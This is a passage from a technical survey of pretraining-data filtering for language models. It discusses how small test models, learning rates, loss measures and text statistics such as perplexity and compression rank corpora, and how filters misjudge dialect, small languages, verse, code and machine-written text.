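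Averaging the last few checkpoints removes some of this noise without extra training, but it doesn't remove differences between seeds. Changing the seed doesn't show how much the results depend on the particular documents if every run uses the same ones. When a filter keeps more text than a test run uses, the developer should draw a new sample for each run, as Penedo and colleagues did.

### How often small models pick the right corpus

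Test models are usually much smaller than the model the developer wants to build, so the ranking of filters has to be the same at both sizes. Magnusson and colleagues measured how often this holds. They assembled 25 training corpora, including C4, FineWeb-Edu and many variants that differ in sources, deduplication or quality classifiers. On each corpus, they trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with 100 tokens per parameter. For each of the 300 pairs of corpora, they checked whether the corpus that produced the better small model also produced the better large one, as measured by average accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks.

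Comparing models with 150 million parameters identified the right corpus in about 80% of pairs, against 50% by chance. Training each one took about 2% of the compute of a large model. That is about nine hours on one H100 at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, an optimistic rate for such a small model. The team also tried eight ways of extrapolating from scaling laws fitted to several small models, but for the same compute, none was more accurate than ranking models of a single size.

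A developer choosing between two cut-offs should probably expect less than 80%, because close pairs are the hardest to rank. The 25 corpora often differ a great deal, while two cut-offs on the same statistic may keep nearly the same text. None of the 25 corpora isolates the effect of a text statistic such as compression ratio or perplexity.

The success rate also depends heavily on the benchmark. ARC Easy gave reliable rankings with 100,000 times less compute than the large models used, while BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, was almost useless at any smaller size. One problem is that a small model's accuracy on hard tasks stays near chance whatever it trained on, though the probability it gives to the correct answer can still rise. On two programming benchmarks, using this probability instead of accuracy raised small models' success at predicting which corpus would give the more accurate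 large model from near chance to about 80%. It didn't help on two mathematics benchmarks. For models closer in size to the large ones, accuracy was the better guide.

Heineman and colleagues used the same corpora and a similar measure, the number of bits per byte that a model needs to encode the correct answer. Over 30 tasks, using this measure raised the share of corpus pairs that models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters ranked in the same order from 77.0% to 83.7%. On a set of mathematics problems, the share rose from 51% to 90%. But Heineman and colleagues also ranked the large models by bits per byte, so these figures show that the measure is steadier but don't show that it predicts accuracy. Averaging checkpoints helped less, raising agreement for 60-million-parameter models from 68.9% to 71.3%.

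### The learning rate can reverse a ranking

Magnusson and colleagues used the same training settings for every corpus at a given size. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) object that a company would tune the settings to the data before a large run. The most important setting is the learning rate, which controls how far the parameters move at each step. They trained models with 125 million parameters on DCLM-Baseline and on a version with stricter deduplication. DCLM-Baseline gave a lower loss and higher benchmark scores at the lower of two typical learning rates, but the stricter version did better on both measures at the slightly higher rate.

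Their explanation starts from the change in held-out loss after one training step:

change in loss ≈ −η · a + (η²/2) · c

Here η is the learning rate, a measures how far a step that improves predictions of the training text also improves predictions of the held-out text, and c measures how sharply the held-out loss curves along that step. Suppose one dataset has a = 1.0 and c = 6, and another has a = 0.9 and c = 2. With η = 0.01, the held-out loss falls by 0.0097 for the first dataset and 0.0089 for the second. With η = 0.1, it falls by 0.07 and 0.08, so the ranking reverses.

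Wang and colleagues therefore recommend training small test models at a very low learning rate, about 10 to 100 times lower than usual. They tried this on 23 versions of training data. Six mixed the high-perplexity tail of a CCNet-style ranking with the rest of the text in different proportions, and four changed the limits of the Gopher repetition rules. At the usual learning rates, dataset rankings from small models correlated below 0.75 with rankings from larger models tuned separately for each dataset. At low rates, the correlation was above 0.92.

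The method's drawback is that a model trained this way learns little. The group says the model's loss then mainly reflects how closely the training text resembles the held-out text, so a developer who chooses unsuitable held-out text will get a stable ranking based on the wrong criterion.

### AutoData's test on a filtered pool

*AutoData*, published in September 2026 by researchers at Weco AI and the University of Amsterdam, reports one of the most complete tests of text statistics so far. The test includes a random baseline, five model sizes, three seeds, and both loss and benchmark scores.

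The pool was ClimbMix, 400 billion tokens of English web text that Nvidia had already grouped by content, scored with reference models and rebalanced. Each method selected 14.4 million of the pool's 553 million documents, or 2.6%. The available statistics were length in tokens, distinct n-gram ratios for n from 1 to 5, and bits per byte under a half-billion-parameter reference model. The researchers also labelled every document with a topic and a format. For part of the pool, a language model counted factual errors, reasoning steps and reasoning errors.

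The researchers had language models write selection programs instead of choosing cut-offs themselves. After each attempt, the system trained four models with 125 million parameters on a sample of the selected text and returned the average result, so that the language model could revise its program. Together, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote 1,200 programs. The researchers ran some searches for low loss and others for high CORE scores, and kept the best program for each goal.

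They compared these two programs with random selection and three methods designed by people. The perplexity filter kept text in the middle of the perplexity range. The DCLM classifier, retrained for this pool, favored text resembling clear explanations and answers to instructions. RegMix used 128 small training runs to predict the best mixture of topics. The table below shows the loss in bits per byte on held-out ClimbMix text, where lower is better.

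| Selection | 125M | 286M | 537M | 897M | 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.9484 | 0.8477 | 0.7806 | 0.7346 | 0.7055 |
| DCLM classifier | 0.9954 | 0.8886 | 0.8202 | 0.7766 | 0.7499 |
| Perplexity, middle band | 0.9605 | 0.8638 | 0.7983 | 0.7545 | 0.7267 |
| RegMix | 0.9550 | 0.8529 | 0.7848 | 0.7401 | 0.7124 |
| Program searched for CORE | 0.9529 | 0.8474 | 0.7791 | 0.7334 | 0.7064 |
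| Program searched for loss | 0.9475 | 0.8473 | 0.7802 | 0.7349 | 0.7065 |

On CORE, which covers 22 tasks here, higher is better. Standard deviations over the three seeds are in brackets.

| Selection | 125M | 286M | 537M | 897M | 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.1041 (0.0125) | 0.1403 (0.0034) | 0.2053 (0.0065) | 0.2364 (0.0011) | 0.2609 (0.0058) |
| DCLM classifier | 0.1043 (0.0028) | 0.1362 (0.0065) | 0.2006 (0.0111) | 0.2245 (0.0027) | 0.2470 (0.0019) |
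| Perplexity, middle band | 0.0933 (0.0051) | 0.1449 (0.0034) | 0.1926 (0.0029) | 0.2276 (0.0080) | 0.2535 (0.0051) |
| RegMix | 0.0999 (0.0080) | 0.1508 (0.0036) | 0.2025 (0.0105) | 0.2319 (0.0072) | 0.2567 (0.0081) |
| Program searched for CORE | 0.1142 (0.0023) | 0.1430 (0.0094) | 0.2009 (0.0015) | 0.2389 (0.0072) | 0.2727 (0.0128) |
| Program searched for loss | 0.1037 (0.0030) | 0.1568 (0.0021) | 0.1959 (0.0004) | 0.2372 (0.0084) | 0.2647 (0.0085) |

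Random selection had a lower loss than all three human-designed methods at every size, and a higher CORE score in 12 of 15 comparisons. The programs did better than random selection, but their loss was never more than 0.2% lower, and no single program kept that lead at every size. The program found by searching for low loss was best at the two smallest sizes but was slightly behind random selection by 897 million parameters, where the program found by searching for a high CORE score still led. At 1.3 billion, both were about level with random selection.

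The CORE results show why a test at one model size can mislead. At 286 million parameters, the program found by searching for low loss beat random selection by 0.0165, far more than the noise between seeds. At 537 million, it scored 0.0094 below random selection. The other program led at 1.3 billion, 0.2727 to 0.2609, but that lead is only about 1.5 times its standard error.

### Conclusive on loss, inconclusive on benchmarks

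At the largest size, the perplexity filter scored 0.2535 on CORE and random selection scored 0.2609. The gap of 0.0074 is about 1.7 times its standard error (Welch's test, p = 0.17), meaning that two equally good methods would produce a gap at least this large in about one experiment in six. The 95% confidence interval for random selection's advantage runs from −0.005 to 0.020. Three seeds are therefore too few to show whether the filter hurt the benchmark scores. If the true difference were 0.0074, a developer would need about ten runs per method for an 80% chance of detecting it.

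The loss figures, 0.7267 and 0.7055 bits per byte, leave no such doubt. The difference is 33 times its standard error, and p is about 0.001. But the held-out text also came from ClimbMix, and this favors random selection because only a random sample keeps the same mix of topics and styles. The result therefore shows that the perplexity filter made the models worse at predicting ClimbMix, but not that it made them worse in general.

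A fairer measurement would use held-out text from outside the pool. The experiment is also weak evidence about raw web text, since Nvidia had already removed much of what a perplexity filter usually catches. The largest models trained on only 5.84 billion tokens, about four per parameter, well short of the 20 that are optimal under the Chinchilla law.

### What the search found

The program searched for loss handles a weakness of perplexity, which is that repeated text looks fluent. It fills a third of its budget at random. For the rest, it computes a diversity score d from the distinct n-gram ratios and a predictability score p that is higher for lower perplexity. Both lie between −1 and 1. They enter a document's total as

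d + p · (d + 1)/2

Predictability therefore adds little to the score unless the text is also varied. A menu that repeats one line might have p = 0.9 and d = −0.9. Its low perplexity adds only 0.9 × 0.05, or 0.045, for a total of −0.86. An article with the same p and d = 0.6 gets 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72, for its perplexity, for a total of 1.32. The program then subtracts points for unusual length or an unusual number of characters per token, and adjusts the score so that common combinations of topic and format don't crowd out the others.

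It puts the candidates in groups of three and picks one from each group, with probability proportional to e raised to the score, rather than applying a cut-off. If the menu and the article share a group with an average page that scores 0, and the other terms make no difference, the article has a 72% chance of being picked, the average page 19% and the menu 8%.

The best programs from the other two language models also limited the damage perplexity can do. Claude's program penalized pages that were both repetitive and easy to predict. Gemini's program chose 85% of its documents at random and used the statistics only to choose the rest. All of these programs stay fairly close to random selection, which is sensible when the pool is already filtered.

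The experiment doesn't show which statistic was most useful. In a separate test on part of the pool, GPT-5.5 searched with different sets of information. Its best loss was 0.95043 with length and n-gram diversity, 0.95037 with perplexity alone, 0.95021 with the annotations and 0.95048 with everything. Random selection got 0.95181, with a standard deviation of 0.00077. The gains over random selection are about two standard deviations, and the differences between the sets are far smaller. If 20 equally good programs had scores that varied as much as random selection's, the best would be expected to score 1.9 standard deviations better than their average by luck alone.

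### Why loss can favor the less accurate model

The small variation between seeds makes loss attractive as a judge, since a developer can detect a difference with few runs. But loss combines two things, how often a model is right and how confident it is. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, separate them in a simple case. A model chooses between two answers, always with confidence c, and is right in a share a of cases. Its loss is

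L = −a ln c − (1 − a) ln(1 − c)

A model that is right 70% of the time with confidence 0.7 has a loss of 0.61. One that is right 80% of the time with confidence 0.99 has a higher loss, 0.93, because its loss on each mistake is 4.6. At that confidence, it would need to be right about 87% of the time to match the first model's loss. Loss can also fall when accuracy falls. If a model is right 90% of the time with a confidence of only 0.6, raising the confidence to 0.8 would lower its loss even if its accuracy fell to 77%.

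Averaging over a long text can also hide mistakes. If a model gives 999 tokens a probability of 0.999 each and the one remaining token 0.001, the average loss is only 0.008, even though that token might be the answer to a question. Veličković and colleagues prove a stronger result for a broad class of models. If such a model can copy some endless string of bits with complete certainty, there are other strings that it copies wrongly while its average loss on them approaches zero.

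To see how often loss is misleading in practice, they trained a model to decide whether a string of up to 16 bits contains an odd number of ones, and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. On new strings of similar length, the correlation between loss and accuracy was −0.94, so checkpoints with lower loss tended to be more accurate. On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate checkpoint had one of the worst losses because it was very confident and sometimes wrong.

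This task is deliberately awkward, and the problem may be smaller with ordinary text. But filtering can create a similar mismatch by making the training text less like the held-out text. A filter might then raise the held-out loss by making the model more confident, even though the model's answers stay the same or improve.

The text used to measure the loss therefore matters as much as the choice of measure. *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection* compared two options using 20 checkpoints of a code model with about 1 billion parameters. Loss on correct answers to programming tasks had rank correlations of 0.74 to 0.96 with actual performance on seven tasks. Loss on held-out text from the training corpus had correlations of only 0.25 to 0.54. These are strikingly low, because scores and losses both tend to improve during a single training run, which makes agreement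 easier than it would be in a comparison between two filters.

### Correlations across corpora, documents and models

Researchers who report that a statistic predicts performance may have compared corpora, documents or models. These comparisons support different claims, and only a comparison of documents directly supports using the statistic as a filter.

To compare corpora, researchers train a model on each one and relate the model's performance to a statistic of the whole corpus. Yin and colleagues based their entropy law on this kind of evidence. Suppose corpora with more code produce models that are better at programming. Code compresses well, so a high compression ratio would correlate with good performance. But the most compressible documents within each corpus might be error logs, and a filter that kept the documents with the highest ratios would select those.

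When models are compared on the same text, those with lower loss often do better on benchmarks too. Because the text is fixed, the differences in loss come from the models, so this correlation gives no reason to prefer documents with low perplexity as training data.

To compare documents, researchers have to measure what each one does to a model. The team behind the code study, at Peking University, did this for 20,000 samples in ten programming languages. They took a model that had trained on 100 billion tokens, trained it for one step on a single sample, and measured the change in its loss on correct answers to programming tasks:

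influence = loss before the step − loss after it

A positive value means the sample helped. As a check, the team ranked the samples by influence and trained the model further on either the top or the bottom half. Over five repetitions, the top half gave better results on most tasks.

Perplexity was little help in finding such samples. Average influence at different levels of perplexity mostly stayed between −0.0004 and 0, while individual samples in the same language typically varied by 0.0005 to 0.002. GPT-4o's ratings of educational value were no more helpful.

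A fixed score might never do well at this, because influence depends on the model's progress and on the task. Influence after 20 billion tokens of training had a rank correlation of 0.56 with influence after 40 billion, but only 0.26 with influence after 100 billion. Influence was more stable later in training, with a correlation of 0.69 between 80 and 100 billion tokens. Samples that helped with DS-1000, a set of data science problems, tended to be worse for HumanEval, with correlations from −0.11 to −0.38 depending on the language.

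Influence measured this way can be a poor guide to choosing training data. On HumanEval's Python problems, the average Python sample slightly raised the loss, while the average AppleScript sample slightly lowered it, but that isn't a good reason to train a Python model on AppleScript. A single step late in training mostly shows what the model can still gain at that point. It also can't show how documents work together, so ten near-copies of a helpful file would all get high scores even though one would be enough.

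### Ordering documents instead of removing them

A developer can also use a text statistic to choose the order of the training documents. *Beyond Random Sampling* reports on more than 200 models trained this way, based on curriculum learning, in which training goes from easy examples to hard ones. The results concern the order of documents, so they are not evidence about filters.

The team first computed correlations among fifteen statistics, which required no training. The eight readability formulas had correlations close to 1, so using more than one adds little. Measures of vocabulary were moderately correlated, at about 0.3 to 0.5. Perplexity and fertility, the average number of tokens per word, had almost no correlation with most of the others. A statistic with low correlations adds different information, but that information may not be useful for choosing training data.

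The team kept six statistics: compression ratio, Flesch Reading Ease, perplexity, fertility, number of tokens, and MTLD, a measure of vocabulary variety designed to depend little on text length. Most of the models had half a billion parameters and trained on 10 billion tokens of English web text. The team judged the models by their average accuracy on eight benchmarks.

When the team sorted the same 10 billion tokens from easy to hard, sorting by most statistics sped up early progress, but most of the advantage had gone by the end. Sorting by MTLD still helped, with a best score 1.8% above that of random order after 17.9% fewer steps. Sorting by perplexity helped early and hurt later, probably because it left the noisiest pages until last. Sorting by compression ratio worked best when the model went from easy to hard ten times, once in each block of a billion tokens. Its best score was then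 2.2% above that of random order, and it matched random order's best score in 41.7% fewer steps.

In the sorted runs, every model trains on the same documents, and only the order changes. Some of the other experiments change the documents too. In one, the team divided the pool into ten equal groups by difficulty and took more text from the harder groups, in proportion to the square of their rank. The hardest group then supplied about a quarter of the training text and the easiest less than 1%. Flesch Reading Ease did best under this scheme, at 1.6% above random order, but that gain could come from the order, the larger share of difficult text, or both.

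The largest gains came from using ordered text as a warm-up. A model that began with text sorted by MTLD and continued on shuffled text scored up to 3.5% higher than one trained on shuffled text throughout. The advantage was still 3.1% after 100 billion tokens, and models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters gained between 2% and 3.2%. The team repeated six other promising settings twice, and the improvements held on average.

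In a follow-up relevant to filtering, the team trained new models for three settings, based on MTLD, number of tokens and compression ratio. For each, they left out the hardest documents by keeping only the text that the original model had read before its best checkpoint, and they shuffled what remained. The new models beat the random baseline but did worse than models that read the same text in order. Part of the benefit of ordering therefore came from postponing documents that a filter could have removed. But the team chose the cut-off using benchmark scores, so a developer would have to test it again on new runs and, ideally, different benchmarks.

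## Inspecting the texts that the statistics misjudge

Test models show whether a filter helps on average, but someone has to read documents to find the ones it misjudges. Choosing carefully what to read saves a lot of time.

### How to audit a filter

The first step is to run every rule on every document in a sample, including documents that an earlier rule has already removed. Pipelines usually stop at the first failure, which makes the early rules look more important than they are. In the pipeline for *Olmo 3* (2025), a family of open language models, length limits removed 40.42% of the pool and symbol limits removed another 22.1%. The same text would survive in any order, but if the symbol limits ran first, their percentage would also include every short page with too many symbols.

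The auditor then reads documents from both ends of the scale and from just above and below the cut-off. The extremes show what the statistic measures in this pool. Documents near the cut-off show what a slightly looser or stricter limit would change. It helps to hide the score and the filter's decision during the reading.

An auditor who oversamples documents near the cut-off has to weight the results to estimate the overall error rate. Suppose a filter removed a million documents, 100,000 of them close to the cut-off. The auditor reads 100 from near the cut-off and finds 40 good ones, then reads 100 from the rest and finds 5. The plain average is 22.5%, but the weighted estimate is 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 5%, or 8.5%. If the auditor finds no good documents in a sample of 100, the true share could still be about 3%.

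In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) audited word lists and toxicity classifiers rather than text statistics, but their questions suit any filter. Two annotators decided whether to remove each of 500 sentences, and could also describe the harm that keeping it and removing it might cause. They would have kept 88.5% of the flagged sentences. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so the share among all flagged sentences may differ.

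The annotators agreed on 85% of their decisions, but two people will often agree by chance when most answers are "keep". Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.46, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. An auditor therefore needs at least two readers and a written rule for borderline cases.

Random samples are a poor way to find problems with rare kinds of text. If one removed document in 1,000 is a poem, a sample of 500 will probably contain none. A reviewer can instead compute the retention rate for each language, topic, format and source, then read the documents in any group with an unusually low or high rate.

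In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) published two small classifiers for this kind of breakdown. One sorts web pages into 24 topics, such as health or history, and the other into 24 formats, such as tutorials or academic writing. The two labels are nearly independent, so a developer needs both. Automatic clustering is a weaker substitute. The clusters in their test followed topic much more closely than format, so a filter could remove most question-and-answer pages without a visible change in any cluster.

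### A large audit of the Gopher rules

*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed published audit of these rules. The researchers collected 10.3 million English-language websites with an "about" page, which they used to identify the site's subject and often its author's occupation and country. They then ran the Gopher rules on another page chosen at random from each site. The table shows what share of pages failed in some of the 50 topics. A page can fail more than one kind of rule.

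| Subject of the website | Any rule | Length | Repetition | Stop words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women's fashion | 47% | 33% | 25% | 20% |
| Furniture and jewelry | 42% | 32% | 23% | 16% |
| Art and galleries | 35% | 28% | 16% | 13% |
| Food and restaurants | 32% | 24% | 14% | 11% |
| Writing and books | 21% | 16% | 10% | 6% |
| Law firms | 19% | 13% | 9% | 5% |

Lucy and colleagues read 20 pages from heavily filtered topics to find out why the rules removed so many. The pages listed product names and specifications, and many had probably relied on pictures. Without the pictures, such pages may contain little of use, so the high removal rate doesn't prove that the rules are wrong. But the training data will still contain less about clothes and art than the web does.

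Across all topics, the length rule affected 20.1% of pages, the repetition rules 13.4%, the stop-word rule 9.7%, and the rule on hash signs and ellipses 0.1%. The rules removed 28.3% of organizations' pages and 25.9% of individuals' pages, although the team had expected the rules to favor organizations, which can pay for editing. Organizations' pages were shorter and more repetitive.

The rules also removed 31% of pages from Eastern Asia and 26% from Northern Europe. But 29% of the Eastern Asian sites were about industrial equipment and production, a topic with a 32% removal rate worldwide. Part of the regional gap therefore comes from subject matter, and an auditor who finds such a gap should compare regions within each topic before attributing it to the filter.

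The same audit covered CCNet's Wikipedia perplexity model. Removing the worst-scoring 10% of all pages eliminated 24% of the fashion pages and 23% of the online shops. Across topics, the perplexity scores closely followed those of a language detector (a rank correlation of 0.86), probably because both score brand names and product codes as unlike English. The correlation with a classifier trained to recognize Wikipedia was only 0.38, so two filters built from the same trusted text can remove quite different subjects.

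### Dialect and informal writing

Phrases such as "he at home" follow the grammar of some dialects but rarely occur in Wikipedia. A reference model trained on Wikipedia gives them low probabilities, so well-formed dialect gets a high perplexity. Informal spelling also raises perplexity. Surface counts misjudge such texts less, except for the 50-word minimum, which removes most social media posts.

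*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 filters on African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammatical rules. One was an n-gram perplexity model, and the rest were mostly classifiers for language, toxicity or quality. On web pages, 13 of the 16 gave lower scores to African American Language than to the English typical of White Americans.

That result depends on how the team found the pages. They took those to which an automatic classifier gave a probability of at least 0.8. Three speakers of African American Language also read texts that the same classifier had picked out of C4, and found features of the dialect in only 31% of those with a probability between 0.8 and 0.9 and 23% of those above 0.9. Many of the other texts were lists of search terms and artists' names. If the pages in the filter test had the same problem, some of them were keyword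 lists that the filter correctly scored low. Anyone who breaks down retention by group should check the group labels in the same way.

The best-known measurements of social bias come from a trained classifier, not a text statistic. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the classifier that OpenAI used to filter GPT-3's training data and ran it on 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. Schools in richer, more urban and more educated areas got higher scores. Each effect was modest. With the other factors held constant, a doubling of local home values raised a school's average score by one percentage point, as did a 17-point increase in the share of adults with a degree. Together, the factors explained 14% of the variation between schools.

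Opinion pieces also scored 5 points lower if they used "I", "we" or "you", and 9 points higher if they were twice as long. Perplexity under a Wikipedia model could have similar biases, but a developer would have to measure them separately, because the two kinds of filter treated topics so differently in the website audit.

### Small languages

Limits chosen for English fail in other languages partly because some languages, such as Chinese and Thai, don't put spaces between words. A program that splits text at spaces can treat a whole paragraph as one very long word, and the page then fails the rules on word length and word count. *FineWeb2* uses a word-splitting program for each language where one exists, and otherwise borrows one from a related language.

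Tokenizers cause a similar problem. On Wikipedia text, Llama 3's tokenizer needs 1.40 tokens per word for English and 10.11 for Telugu, a language of southern India. A limit suited to English, whether on tokens per character or per word, would remove nearly all Telugu text, however well written.

Stop-word lists can contain the wrong words even when each language has its own list. *FineWeb2* builds its lists from the most frequent words in each language's Wikipedia, but some of these Wikipedias contained so much English that English words dominated the list. A filter using such a list would keep English pages and drop good pages in the intended language.

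The team then compared several ways of moving the limits from English to other languages, training 207 models in nine languages. No method was best for every group of rules, and the final pipeline uses three:

- For the Gopher repetition rules, the limit lies as many standard deviations from the language's mean as the English limit lies from the English mean. Suppose the English limit is 0.20, with a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.05. In a language with a mean of 0.08 and a standard deviation of 0.06, the limit becomes 0.26.
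- For the other Gopher rules, the limit removes the same share of the language's reference text, usually Wikipedia, as the English limit removes in English.
- For the rules from FineWeb, the limit removes the most extreme 10% of that reference text.

Filtering with these limits improved the models in all nine languages, but the limits depend on the reference text. If a language's Wikipedia consists mainly of short entries written from a template, the limits will suit those entries and may remove ordinary prose.

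Corpora for small languages also have the opposite error, in which they include pages written in a large related language. In some corpora, these pages made up more than 90% of the documents. For each language, the team listed words that are common in it and rare in others. In about a third of some 1,900 languages, more than 10% of documents contained none of the listed words. Removing most of those documents raised precision, the share of documents in the right language, by almost 30% in some of the languages that people checked by hand.

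The remaining text can come from a narrow range of sources. In 1,320 of the 1,868 final corpora, each for one language in one script, more than half of the documents came from websites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. No text statistic would reveal this, since both kinds of text are fluent and well punctuated, but a breakdown by source does.

Manoj and colleagues found that their checks flagged an unusually large share of machine-written Malayalam, mainly for repeated words or characters and poor coherence. The language models may have written Malayalam badly, or the checks' limits may not suit the language, and only someone who reads Malayalam can tell which. Filters based on token frequencies pose a further risk because they remove most text in any language that makes up a small share of the pool.

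### Verse, dialogue, code and other unusual layouts

Poems and songs mostly fail because of their layout. In a 24-line song whose four-line chorus appears three times, eight lines are copies, or 33%, which is over the Gopher limit of 30%. Short lines can also break the FineWeb rule on lines under 30 characters, and many poets leave out the punctuation that other rules require. *Polish ModernBERT* (2026), on a Polish language model, describes a pipeline that removes every document shorter than 500 characters. This excludes any haiku or limerick on its own page, though a sonnet of about 600 characters is long enough.

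Trained classifiers also have trouble with verse. Gururangan and colleagues scored Pulitzer Prize-winning books and found that poetry and plays got lower scores than nonfiction and novels, and lower even than amateur fan fiction. In the tests by Deas and colleagues, 12 of the 16 filters were more likely to keep tweets than hip hop lyrics.

Conversation is easy to misjudge by syntactic depth. "Yes." has a dependency depth of 0 and "I know." has a depth of 1, so a transcript full of such replies scores like a website menu. It also has many short lines. Joining consecutive turns by the same speaker before scoring helps with both problems. Spoken language doesn't always score badly, however. Eleven of the 16 filters that Deas and colleagues tested were more likely to keep interview transcripts than tweets or lyrics.

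Code can fail filters based on any of the four kinds of statistic. It has a high compression ratio, low perplexity per token and no sentences, and it can also exceed limits on surface counts such as symbol density. The Gopher symbol rule affects few web pages, but it can reject Python code, where a hash sign starts a comment. A script with 300 words and 40 comments has a symbol-to-word ratio of 0.13, above the limit of 0.1. The safest approach is to identify code first and filter it separately.

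Mathematical pages often break the rule that 80% of words must contain a letter. The equation "x = 2 y + 3", written with spaces, counts as six words, and only two of them contain a letter. A page with 200 words of explanation and 60 separate numbers and operators fails, at 77% (200/260). The Polish pipeline removes single sentences instead of pages, dropping any sentence of more than 100 characters in which letters make up less than 40%. This would remove a long calculation written in digits but might keep the same calculation in LaTeX, a typesetting language that spells out many symbols as words.

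A railway timetable fails almost every test because it has few letters, hardly any stop words, many repeated strings and no sentences. A developer can spot tables more reliably in the HTML, before text extraction removes the rows and columns.

A scanned book may be excellent but badly transcribed. If the scanning software gets one letter in 50 wrong, about 10% of five-letter words contain an error. If each damaged word adds 15 bits to a reference model's loss, the average loss rises by about 1.4 bits per word, which multiplies the perplexity per word by 2.7. Scanning errors also lower the count of stop words, for example when "the" becomes "tbe".

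*The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) describes a French-English model trained partly on scanned collections. It reports that perplexity helped identify bad scans, but the developers had to read samples and set a separate limit by hand for each corpus. In a later version of the dataset, they switched to the accuracy scores that the scanning software had supplied with the text. Those scores are better where they exist, because old spelling or an unusual subject also raises perplexity.

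### Bad text that passes

Spam with good grammar, such as the politely written roulette advertisement, passes every kind of statistic. Some of it resembles a dialect. Readers found features of African American Language in some C4 texts, but thought 51% of these texts were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of those didn't seem to be written by a person at all, and others came from companies imitating the dialect in their marketing.

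Leftover HTML tags can make gibberish look fluent, because they are very predictable and so lower a page's perplexity. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examines pages of endless machine-generated nonsense that website owners use to trap crawlers. Removing the tags from these pages roughly doubled the median perplexity of the nonsense. Perplexity is therefore meaningful only for text that has been extracted from the HTML.

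Templated pages are harder to catch because each one looks fine on its own, and the template shows only when pages are compared. For example, a 300-word page about plumbers might exist in thousands of versions, with the town's name and other details changed in 12 places.

Even a search for near-duplicates can miss it. The page has 296 five-word sequences, and each changed word affects five of them, so two versions share 236 sequences out of a combined 356. The similarity s is 0.66. *FineWeb2* searches for near-duplicates with MinHash, a method that compares small random samples of these sequences. With its settings, the chance of matching two pages is

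1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

which is 41% here. With thousands of versions in the pool, most pages would match at least one other, but a template with only a few versions could easily survive. Another check is to join 15 or so pages from the same site and compress them together. If the compression ratio is far higher than for the pages separately, they probably share a template.

### Why no statistic checks truth

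The false sentence "The capital of France is Copenhagen" has the same dependency depth as the correct one about Paris, and neither contains repetition that gzip could compress. Their Flesch Reading Ease scores differ, at 73.8 for Paris and 45.6 for Copenhagen, but only because "Copenhagen" has two more syllables than "Paris". The true sentence "The capital of Denmark is Copenhagen" scores even lower, at 31.5.

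Perplexity comes closest to detecting a factual error, since a good reference model gives "Paris" a higher probability than "Copenhagen". But averaging hides the error in a longer text. In a 1,000-token article with a perplexity of 16, a "Copenhagen" that takes 10 bits more to encode than "Paris" raises the perplexity only to 16.1. Surprising facts also take extra bits, while a popular myth takes very few because it appears often in the reference model's training data.

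Trained classifiers don't necessarily judge accuracy any better. Gururangan and colleagues ran the GPT-3 filter on 9,900 articles from news sources that fact-checkers rate as reliable and 7,700 from unreliable ones, and found no significant difference in the scores. A developer who cares about accuracy needs people or a language model to check a text's claims against other sources.

### Machine-written text

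Text from language models isn't necessarily bad training data, but a developer should know whether a filter increases its share. Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, compared human and machine text using 200 samples from a public dataset. The machine text was more predictable to GPT-2, with an average perplexity of 30.2 against 40.0 for the human text. But it compressed less well with gzip, at a ratio of about 1.70 against 1.85, so the two statistics rank the texts' predictability in opposite orders.

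These results suggest that language models choose safe continuations but draw on a wider vocabulary than people do. Length might also explain why gzip compressed the human texts better. In the larger dataset, human texts contained an average of 61.6 verbs and machine texts 50.2, so the human texts were probably longer, and longer texts compress better. Length can't explain the machine texts' lower perplexity, because shorter texts usually have higher perplexity. Most of the machine text came from Bloomz, a model from 2022, and newer models may write differently.

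Selecting texts for low perplexity favors the machine text, and so does selecting for low compression ratios, as ZIP does. Combining the two criteria would make the bias worse. But neither statistic reliably separates the two kinds of text. If the gzip scores follow a bell curve, a cut-off halfway between the two averages would misclassify about a quarter of the texts.

Machine text also differs in sentence structure. Ju, Blix and Williams (2025), in *Domain Regeneration*, gave language models the openings of Wikipedia and news articles, or the titles of questions from an online forum, and had the models write the rest. They then measured parse depth, which is the number of levels in a tree that groups words into phrases and phrases into larger phrases. Dependency depth uses a different kind of tree.

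Text from Llama models with 70 billion parameters was syntactically deeper on average than human text in all three collections: news, Wikipedia and forum answers. Longer sentences don't fully explain this, since the Llama version of Wikipedia averaged 23.2 words per sentence and the original 24.9. Syntactic depth varied less in the Llama text than in the human text for news and Wikipedia, but not for forum answers. Reading difficulty varied less in all three.

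A narrower spread gives machine text an advantage under any filter that removes both extremes. Suppose human and machine texts both follow a bell curve with the same average syntactic depth, but the machine texts have a 20% smaller standard deviation. Limits that remove 10% of the human texts would remove only 4% of the machine texts.

### Likely errors by type of document

The table is for a hypothetical filter that applies Gopher-style rules and also removes documents with a high compression ratio, a high perplexity under a Wikipedia model, or an unusually high or low dependency depth. "Drops" means the filter is likely to remove good text, and "keeps" means it is likely to let the text through.

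| Document type | Surface counts | Compression | Perplexity | Sentence structure | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialect, informal writing | Drops short posts | Little effect | Drops | More parser errors | Have speakers of the dialect read dropped texts |
| Small languages | Drops under English limits | Depends on the script | Unreliable with little reference text | Often no good parser | Compare retention by language, with native readers |
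| Poems and songs | Drops | Drops songs with long choruses | Often drops | Unreliable | Compute the retention rate for verse alone |
| Dialogue | Drops if lines are short | Little effect | Varies | Drops as too shallow | Join turns by the same speaker and rescore |
| Code | Drops | Drops | Varies | Meaningless | Identify code first and filter it separately |
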